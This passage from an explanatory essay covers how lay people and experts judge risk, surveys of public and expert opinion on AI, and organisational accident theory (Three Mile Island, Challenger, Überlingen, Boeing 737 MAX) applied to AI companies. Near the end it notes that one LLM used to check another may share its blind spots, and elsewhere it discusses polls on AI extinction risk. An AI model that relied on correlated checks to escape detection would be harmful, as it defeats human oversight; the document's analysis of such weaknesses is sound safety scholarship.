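The study compared only two organisations, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. It also measured how audiences saw the forecasts and the planners, not whether the forecasts came true. Mountain's restraint also benefited its planners, since they limited lay participation in the modelling. A resident who wanted to challenge the assumptions might have preferred Ocean's detail, if somebody also explained how uncertain it was.

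### Where AI developers, users and the public would fall

If AI followed MacKenzie's pattern, developers would have moderate doubts, committed users would have few, and people who dislike the technology would have many. Some of the interview evidence fits. CNTI's weekly chatbot users trusted links, while most of Knor's students were put off asking chatbots about politics by errors they imagined. Interpretability researchers also readily admit how little of a model they can explain. But these studies used different questions with different people in different countries, so their results can't be combined to compare the three groups' levels of doubt.

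People can also use a technology heavily without being committed to it. A programmer who chose an AI agent and a call-centre worker whose manager insists on one may use it for the same number of hours but trust it to very different degrees. "Developers" includes people who train, test and sell models, many of whom also use them in their own work, so Lahsen's difficulty in separating producers from users applies here too. A company's published doubts are a poor guide to what its staff think, because a warning about a product can also advertise its power.

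Confidence in AI can mean confidence in what it can do or confidence that people can control it. Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, has great confidence in what AI will be able to do and almost none in anyone's ability to control it. Someone who thinks chatbots are useless may not fear them. If a survey asked both people how far they "trust AI", they could give the same low score for opposite reasons.

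A better survey would ask about something checkable. Researchers could ask developers, daily users and non-users to estimate what percentage of a particular model's references exist when it works without web search, and to give a range for how far off they might be. They could then look the references up. If MacKenzie's trough holds, daily users would give the narrowest ranges, but the trough does not predict whether their estimates would also be the least accurate.

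To separate the effects of closeness from those of allegiance, the researchers would also need to record each person's job, financial stake and attitude to rival ways of doing the work. Following the same people for several years would help, because some users will go to work for AI companies. Closeness is probably the cause if they become more doubtful after the move, but not if they were already more doubtful when they applied. If Lahsen's finding about climate models carries over to AI, the best estimates might come from users who check references for a living, such as librarians.

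## How lay people and experts judge risk

A librarian can look up a chatbot's references and count how many are false. Judging whether the chatbot is risky is harder, partly because people mean different things by "risk".

Engineers and insurers often use "risk" to mean expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose accidents in a country's mines kill about 100 people a year, usually one at a time, and a dam above a town has a 1 in 100 chance each year of bursting and killing 10,000. The expected harm is about 100 deaths a year in both cases, but many people would still call the dam riskier. They are judging perceived risk, which is how risky something seems to a person, whatever factors that person considers.

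### How Slovic and his colleagues measured perceived risk

In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began to measure perceived risk by asking people for numbers and looking for patterns in the answers, an approach known as psychometric research. For *Rating the Risks* they asked 15 experts and three lay groups (members of the League of Women Voters, students and members of a community club) to rank 30 activities and technologies, such as vaccinations, swimming and handguns, by the risk of dying from each, including deaths among bystanders. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed 20 times as risky scored 200.

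The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, the club members eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts thought surgery, swimming and X-rays were riskier than the lay groups did.

The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay ratings followed them only moderately. Some of the difference came from how many deaths lay people expected in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. Together, those figures give roughly one expected death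 every 600 years from that accident, so someone who counts expected deaths will rank nuclear power well down the list. The calculation leaves out cancers that appear years later, and it is based on models of reactors rather than a record of such accidents.

Disasters matter for only a few of the 30 items, so the researchers also asked all four groups to rate each item on nine scales. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) gives the wording. Six scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether people can avoid it through skill, and how new it is. The other three covered whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

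Answers on some scales rose and fell together. For example, people usually thought the hazards they dreaded were also deadly. Factor analysis uses such correlations to find a few combined scores that summarize the full set, and here two were enough. One score, dread, was high for hazards that people feared at gut level and thought catastrophic and fatal. The other, unfamiliarity, which the researchers called "unknown risk", was high for hazards that seemed new, did their harm slowly and were poorly understood. In later studies, dread was also associated with a lack of control and an unfair spread of risks and benefits.

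Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people thought them more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded. The experts' average answers on the nine scales were much like everyone else's, but their risk ratings were unrelated to any of them. The experts evidently saw that nuclear power was dreaded and involuntary but did not count this as part of its risk.

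### How well the findings have held up

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, 33 of whom rated risks. The participants' ranking of hazards correlated at 0.83 with the ranking from the 1970s, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Handguns now came first and nuclear power second, and dread and unfamiliarity again accounted for most of the pattern. In the original study, people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but in 2013 there was no clear link between the two. The later group wanted skiing to be about 12 times safer and found the present risk of smoking about acceptable. These answers are odd enough that somebody should repeat this part of the study before anyone relies on it.

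Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 people rate hazards that included global warming and fake news. Dread and unfamiliarity appeared clearly in the group's average ratings but only modestly in individuals' answers. A claim that "the public dreads" something therefore describes an average, and many people may judge the hazard differently. The study also found that the more beneficial people thought something was, the less risky they thought it was. If that applies to AI, an enthusiast and a critic may disagree about its dangers partly because they disagree about its benefits.

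### Errors or values

Some risk specialists treat the gap between lay ratings and death counts as a mistake caused by ignorance or by the press's focus on disasters. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) accepts that lay people sometimes lack information, but argues that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out.

Consent is the clearest example. Suppose two hospitals use the same chatbot to draft discharge letters, with an expected harm of one death a year at each. St Mary's tells patients and offers them a letter written by a doctor instead, while St John's tells them nothing. A patient at St John's could understand all the figures and still object. She could also object that the system was unfair if its errors fell mostly on elderly patients while the time saved benefited everyone else. A more accurate count of deaths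 would not answer either objection.

Control is harder to classify. Some people feel safer driving than flying because they are at the wheel. They may value making their own decisions, which is a preference, or they may think their skill will keep them alive, which is a prediction that accident records can test. Dread can also rest on a factual belief, such as that a bad year for nuclear power would kill 100,000 people. When scientists understand a hazard poorly, its unfamiliarity is a reason to distrust the estimate of expected harm itself.

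One way to separate errors from values in people's risk ratings is to give them the best figures and ask them to rate the risk again. People who change their ratings were probably relying on wrong numbers, while those who don't may be expressing a value or may disbelieve the figures.

Acting on a sincere value can still lead to more deaths. If the same money could prevent ten road deaths or one death from a hazard that people dread more, a government that follows public dread lets nine more people die. Fear is itself a harm, so reducing it has some value, but a politician who chose the dreaded hazard would have to explain why that was worth nine lives. A similar objection to giving weight to consent is weaker, because people often accept a rule that protects their right to refuse even when the rule has drawbacks.

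Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine existing studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately than the public, or even differently, though the dispute usually rests on the assumption that experts at least have the facts right. Some early studies had weak methods, and in later ones the experts also differed from the lay people in social background, which affects judgements of risk. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, then compared insurance underwriters, who assess risks for a living, with university students. The underwriters estimated the chances of dying from various causes only slightly better. Both groups overestimated those chances but ranked the causes quite well.

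Experts also disagree among themselves. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) reports that toxicologists in industry, universities and government gave different answers about chemical risks and were sharply divided on whether animal studies can predict effects on people. Underwriters and toxicologists can learn from death records and laboratory results. No such records exist for an AI catastrophe, so there is less reason to treat AI experts' estimates as correct and the public's answers as wrong when they differ.

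### American opinion in 2026

Most surveys on AI ask how people feel about it, not how many deaths they expect. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults about the increased use of AI in daily life. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021, while 9 per cent were more excited than concerned and 37 per cent felt both equally. Among adults under 30, 55 per cent were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of that age group had been. Seventy-one per cent of all adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

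Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared Pew's result with four other random-sample surveys. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, but by very different margins. Pew's question had a middle answer, while a Quinnipiac University poll in March asked people to choose between more harm and more good. In the Quinnipiac poll, 55 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good. Among people who took a side, 85 per cent were negative in Pew's survey and 62 per cent in Quinnipiac's.

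The negative share is nearly the same in both surveys, but the positive share is almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's. Perhaps most people who feel equally concerned and excited expect AI to do more good than harm when they have to choose. The questions also measure different things, because someone can worry a great deal about a technology and still expect it to do good overall.

A change in wording may also explain some of the early rise in concern. Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples of what they do, which may have sounded less worrying than "AI" does now. The continuing rise among young adults since then is harder to explain by wording.

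In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser fairly concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably be very concerned, so the poll does not show that most Americans think extinction is likely.

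Americans have become more worried about AI while using it more. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 49 per cent of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024. Forty per cent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected it to be good. Adults under 30 are especially likely to use AI, and 48 per cent of them expected it to be bad for society. Yet 30 per cent of all adults, or about three-fifths of chatbot users, said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it. People can find chatbots useful and still expect AI to be bad for society.

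### Opinion in Britain and elsewhere

British opinion is also more negative than positive. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,000 UK adults by the polling firm Opinium. Forty-one per cent were afraid of AI. Twenty-four per cent thought it was positive for humanity and 39 per cent disagreed. Almost half would rather avoid it, but more people expected to use it in future (43 per cent) than did not (26 per cent).

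Many British respondents doubted that AI's benefits would be shared fairly, a concern that expected harm leaves out. Sixty-five per cent of the public thought the economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 58 per cent of employers agreed. Only 7 per cent of the public expected everyone to share the benefits fairly. People might hold this view even if they expected AI to make the country richer.

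People were more pessimistic about AI's effects on others than on themselves. Sixty per cent thought AI had damaged other people's ability to think, but only 27 per cent thought it had damaged their own. Most of the public expected widespread unemployment, while 55 per cent of workers were not worried about losing their own jobs to AI. Workers may know their own jobs better than they know the economy, or they may underestimate their own risk, and the survey can't show which.

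Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives the share of people in over 30 countries who agreed with eight statements about AI in 2025. Agreement was very high in Indonesia and China, where people were also optimistic, and among the lowest in Japan. But the statements covered nervousness as well as excitement and trust, so Japan's consistently low agreement may partly reflect a reluctance to agree with survey statements of any kind. It is therefore weak evidence that the Japanese are pessimistic about AI. Rankings of countries by a single statement have the same problem.

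### How AI experts differ from the public

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions between August and October 2024. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, some of which were on policy or ethics.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
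| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

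The experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI in general, but they worried just as much about several specific problems. They were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect job losses among truck drivers. On regulation, 56 per cent of experts and about six in ten of the public were more afraid that the government would do too little than too much. Persuading the public to share the experts' opinions would therefore do little to reduce the demand for rules.

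Experts' views varied with their sex and employer. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected a positive effect on the country. Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent, still nearly three times the public's 17 per cent, so the mix of sexes explains only a small part of the gap. Sixty per cent of university experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts in private companies. The AI experts' answers, like the toxicologists', varied with their employer, which suggests that interests or outlook matter as well as knowledge.

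*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares 2025 survey answers from 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans. Eighty-three per cent of the public respondents and 46 per cent of the practitioners thought AI was having a negative effect on society. The practitioners were much less optimistic about AI than Pew's experts. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people swap survey answers, so the percentages do not represent any wider population.

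Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be allowed to train models on copyrighted work without explicit consent. Ninety per cent of the public and 64 per cent of practitioners were opposed, while 4 per cent of the public and 31 per cent of practitioners were in favour. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find seeking permission burdensome and may gain in pay or promotion from faster work. Knowledge is unlikely to settle this difference, because the two groups could agree on how training works and still disagree about what companies owe authors.

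### The deficit model

The deficit model is the view that the public resists a technology mainly because it lacks knowledge. If the model is right, better-informed people should be more favourable to the technology, and teaching people about it should make them more favourable. The gap between AI experts and the public seems to fit the model, but it could exist even if knowledge had no effect on opinion, because people who already like AI are more likely to make a career in it and 76 per cent of the experts expected to benefit personally.

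Surveys of science in general give the model a little support. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found a small positive correlation between knowledge of scientific facts and favourable attitudes to science. The correlation varied between fields, so a result about science as a whole is a poor guide to attitudes to any single technology.

Using cross-country data and six further studies, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy were typically more receptive to AI. They were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities, but they did not rate it as more capable or more ethical than better-informed people did. Weizenbaum predicted in the 1960s that understanding a program would destroy its magic, and these findings suggest it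 may also remove some of the program's appeal.

This result is compatible with the experts' optimism. Being receptive to AI means being willing to use it, and a person can be willing to use a chatbot while expecting AI to harm society, as many young Americans do. These studies also measured literacy among ordinary consumers, few of whom had a career in AI. Loakman and Lin offer a rough check on the deficit model, because about 30 per cent of their public respondents worked in technology outside AI. These respondents presumably knew more about computing than the rest, but there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' views. With a sample of 212, though, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

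The British public's median guess was that 35 per cent of UK workers are in jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, while the International Monetary Fund's estimate is 70 per cent. A campaign to correct this mistake might make people more worried about jobs or more hopeful about productivity, and its organisers could not count on either reaction.

Attitudes did change when people heard new arguments at a Harvard event in March 2026, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a moderated conversation, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 gave survey answers before and after the event that the researchers could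 match. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Before the event, familiarity had made no significant difference to people's estimates. After about an hour, the newcomers had also gained the most confidence in their answers.

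Here information made people more worried, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. The evidence is limited because everyone had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. People may also have given the answer that the talk seemed to call for. A persuasive speaker could explain the newcomers' change of mind just as well as better understanding could. A talk by an equally able sceptic might have lowered their estimates.

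People who fear an AI catastrophe can also hold a version of the deficit model, if they think the unconcerned haven't heard the arguments. Field's suggestion that sceptical AI researchers do not know the safety literature is close to this. Both versions explain disagreement as a lack of information and overlook people who have the information but weigh it differently.

The model can also lead officials to answer the wrong question. Care.data was an English project to link family doctors' patient records with hospital data. In *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, Hetan Shah (2026), who heads the British Academy, blames its failure on a lack of public engagement and on its promoters' belief that it was obviously good. His article argues for his own disciplines and does not test other explanations. Still, a patient who understood exactly how the records would be linked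 could have wanted to know who would see hers and whether she could refuse, which a leaflet about the benefits to medical research would not have told her.

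## How organisations cause and prevent accidents

Some researchers study accidents by asking about the people and rules around a technology, much as a patient does when she asks who will see her records and whether she can refuse. The sociologist Charles Perrow traced certain disasters to how a system's parts fit together. Another sociologist, Diane Vaughan, studied how an organisation's staff come to accept warning signs as normal. The engineer Nancy Leveson looks for gaps in how people and machines control a hazard. Scholars now apply all three approaches to the companies that build AI.

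### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained away from the reactor. A control-room light went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument led them to think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

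In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow attributed the disaster to two properties of the plant. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. It has tight coupling when one step follows another so quickly that there is no time to stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can usually rearrange a lecture that clashes with another. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. A nuclear plant has both properties, so Perrow expected small failures, each harmless alone, to combine unexpectedly sooner or later. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

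Perrow argued that each new alarm or backup is one more part that can interact with the others, so a precaution may make the system more dangerous. He thought societies should give up some technologies, including nuclear power, instead of adding more safeguards to them.

Three Mile Island does not fit Perrow's theory perfectly, because somebody had foreseen the combination of failures. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the manufacturer wanted to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adds that operators at Three Mile Island dealt with routine faults informally and without reporting them,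 until their practice was far from the written procedures. Better communication might therefore have prevented this accident. Perrow could reply that some other combination would have caused an accident later, but that is hard to test, because the theory sets no date by which the accident must happen.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Vaughan calls it the normalisation of deviance when departures from a safety standard come to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

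Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets from steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, with the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how that expectation changed.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
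| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened slightly instead of closing | Thiokol planned no further tests of the gap; NASA engineers objected to the design in two memos, and the Commission found no reply |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches | Left the damage out of the next flight's readiness review |
| December 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not work | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
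| February 1984 | Two rings eroded on the tenth flight | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past several main rings | Called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A main ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup eroded too | Put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for the next six flights |

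The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette. Each safe return made the damage look more tolerable, although it showed only that the backup or the remaining rubber had been enough that time.

One safety check even made the damage worse. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to test for leaks. The air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and jets of hot gas later came through the holes. As technicians raised the pressure of this test on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage at those joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Engineers knew about the connection, but they used the higher pressure because at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. Perrow would have recognised this as a safeguard interacting with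 the parts it was meant to protect.

The managers who issued the waivers were following a procedure in NASA's rules, although they look like rule-breakers who cared more about the schedule than about lives. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan describes how her own early mistakes exposed mistakes in the documentary record and led her to a revisionist account, in which the managers were competent people who sincerely thought the shuttle was safe to fly. If she is right, more rules would have done little good, because the managers had accepted the damage by following rules.

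The Commission's evidence suggests that not everyone shared this belief. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem, but admitted that he had not told "the right people". As in MacKenzie's study of missiles, some of those closest to the hardware had more doubts than the managers who relied on their figures.

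### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall below freezing overnight. Cold rubber springs back more slowly. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a real booster, the ring had to regain contact within a fraction of a second.

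Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. According to testimony in the fifth chapter of the Presidential Commission's report, George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the advice, but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation. Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly. That night its staff had tried to show that it was not, he said, but "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

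The officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, a shuttle manager at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, decided not to tell them. The head of the centre said the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell them either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's division into levels and departments keeps information from people who need it, even if nobody intends to hide anything. The Commission's chapter on safety staff reports that no one thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

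Managers had also misread the temperature record. They compared only the flights with ring damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Across all 24 flights, rings were damaged on three of the 20 at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300.

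In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from its fuel tank had struck a wing. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* reports that NASA had gradually come to treat foam strikes as normal, as it had the eroded rings. Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the accident board's report, so the chapter does not independently confirm her theory. Still, the accident suggests that knowing about Challenger for 17 years was not enough to stop the same thing happening again.

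### Accidents in which no part fails

In 2002 two aircraft were on converging paths over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-warning systems worked, instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend, but a controller on the ground told the first crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, both aircraft went down, and 71 people died. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, refers to such a collision to show how much depends on a rule about whom pilots should obey. Pilots would have needed that rule even if the warning systems had been more reliable.

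System safety is the engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of a whole system, not of its separate parts. Leveson defines it as the management of hazards, from finding them to eliminating or controlling them. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as two aircraft converging at the same height. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses Leveson's work to argue that reliable parts are neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. For example, flying is safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

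A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft discharge letters could harm a patient even if no part of the process fails. Suppose a ward stops an elderly man's blood thinner for an operation and expects his family doctor to restart it. The chatbot correctly lists the medicines he is taking on the day he leaves, so the blood thinner isn't on the list. The ward doctor checks the list against the record, finds that they match and signs the letter. The family doctor assumes the list is complete and doesn't restart the blood thinner, and the man has a stroke. Testing the chatbot would not have revealed the problem, because its list was accurate.

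To find such hazards in advance, Leveson developed a method called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. They then look for ways an instruction could be wrong, late or missing. At the hospital, they might notice that the ward doctor never finds out what family doctors do with the letters. The method doesn't require an estimate of how likely a mistake is, which is useful when nobody has a sound one. The best remedy is to remove the hazard. The hospital could have its pharmacy send the family doctor a list of every medicine, marked "continue", "stop" or "restart on this date", so that the chatbot no longer wrote that part of the letter.

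This partly answers Perrow, because redesign can make a system both safer and simpler. But analysts can only find hazards in what they have put in the diagram. Kroll and colleagues, who recommend the method, warn that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed a detailed analysis.

### Organisations that have few accidents

Other researchers doubted Perrow's pessimism because some organisations seemed to run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied several of these, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes the practices they share. Staff treat small irregularities as information about the system, respect maintenance as much as new equipment, and check one another's work. When something goes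 wrong, they ask what to change before asking whom to punish. Junior staff can stop an operation that looks unsafe.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which checks that submarines' hulls are sound, is a well-known example of an organisation working to prevent accidents. Since the programme began in the 1960s, the Navy has lost one submarine, the USS Scorpion. The Navy had cut safety work from the Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service sooner, but the cause of its loss remains uncertain.

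The software industry has a version of the same idea in site reliability engineering, which Google developed to keep its services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, perhaps 43 minutes of downtime a month. Once a service has used up this "error budget", its engineers stop releasing new features and work on stability. Senior managers can overrule them, but have to justify it afterwards. Boisjoly could raise his concern and still lose because NASA and Thiokol had not agreed beforehand on what would stop a launch, or had agreed and then waived it. With an error budget, managers settle the question before anyone is under pressure. This works for downtime because downtime is frequent and easy to measure, unlike most of the serious harms that people fear from AI.

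The high-reliability research has its own weakness, because researchers chose these organisations for their good records, and a good record can be luck. Before January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12 per cent. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, and found many close calls. Researchers therefore need to look at how an organisation handles near misses as well as how many disasters it has had.

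### Two safeguards with a shared cause

Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree about redundancy, which means putting a second safeguard behind the first. Suppose the hospital has a pharmacist and a separate computer program check every letter for missing medicines, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same letter is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

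Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both. The patient's record might omit a medicine, for example, so that neither the pharmacist nor the program could tell that it was missing from the letter. This shared cause occurs once in 10,000 uses. Each safeguard also has nine failures in 10,000 uses that are its own, and these sometimes coincide by chance. The total is

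0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) = 0.00010081

or about once in 10,000. The two safeguards fail together about 100 times as often as the first calculation suggested, and nearly all of those failures come from the shared cause. A third checker who used the same record would barely change the figure. The hospital would gain more by asking patients what they normally take, because this attacks the shared cause.

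Challenger's rings had a problem like this. The pressure that pushed the main ring out of place also opened the gap that the backup had to fill, and the cold stiffened both. Managers kept relying on the backup after NASA had formally declared that they could not. Kroll and colleagues warn against multiplying small failure probabilities together, especially when the parts' manufacturers supply the figures. An AI company that uses one LLM to check another's answers should be similarly cautious, because if both models were trained on much the same text, the second may miss the first's mistakes. Tests of each model alone would not reveal this, so the company has to test them together.

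### Four mechanisms and the Boeing 737 MAX

Barkett and colleagues argue that the organisations building AI may drift towards failure as NASA did, however capable or well designed their models are. They identify four mechanisms in past disasters and look for each in AI companies.

| Mechanism | What it means | Where they see it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Deadlines and competition make safety work look like an obstacle | Rivalry between leading companies, and between the United States and China |
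| False assurance from past success | People treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Good test scores and earlier releases that caused no visible catastrophe |
| Structural secrecy | Information does not reach the people who could act on it | Separate safety, product and leadership teams |
| Weakened oversight | The regulator comes to depend on the organisation it regulates | Companies that write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

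Challenger illustrates production pressure and false assurance especially well, Three Mile Island illustrates structural secrecy, and the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates weakened oversight. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing modified its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data made it push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

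As with engine tests, the FAA had delegated much of the safety analysis to the manufacturer's own employees. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing had also argued that the system's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the version on the airliner differed in important ways. Every test depends on a judgement of similarity like this one, and here the company making it had a lot to lose from a delay.

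Several of the remedies Barkett and colleagues propose follow directly from these cases. Safety staff should not report to the managers who set release dates. A company that releases a model in stages should have to show that the model is safe before each new stage, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch the engineers had to show that launching was unsafe. Outside investigators should be as independent as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents separately from the FAA and publishes its findings in full.

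The evidence that AI companies are already drifting is thinner. Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned and complained that their employers put products first. These accounts matter, since Boisjoly's warnings also came from an insider. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, and much of the other support is general argument about competition. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the signs they list also fit organisations that are learning and adapting in difficult conditions.

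### Unlearned lessons and models in isolation

Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from a wider range of disasters. Organisations underestimate risks, reward the wrong things, constantly rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and they pass responsibility down to the system's operators.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shows how an organisation can get rid of bad news. The bank's own stress test found that a rise in interest rates would hurt it badly, so its risk department changed the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, the bank failed after selling bonds at a loss. In AI, the misplaced assumption may be harder to notice. An American healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients with the same conditions, so the algorithm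 underestimated their needs, although its developers had worried about bias.

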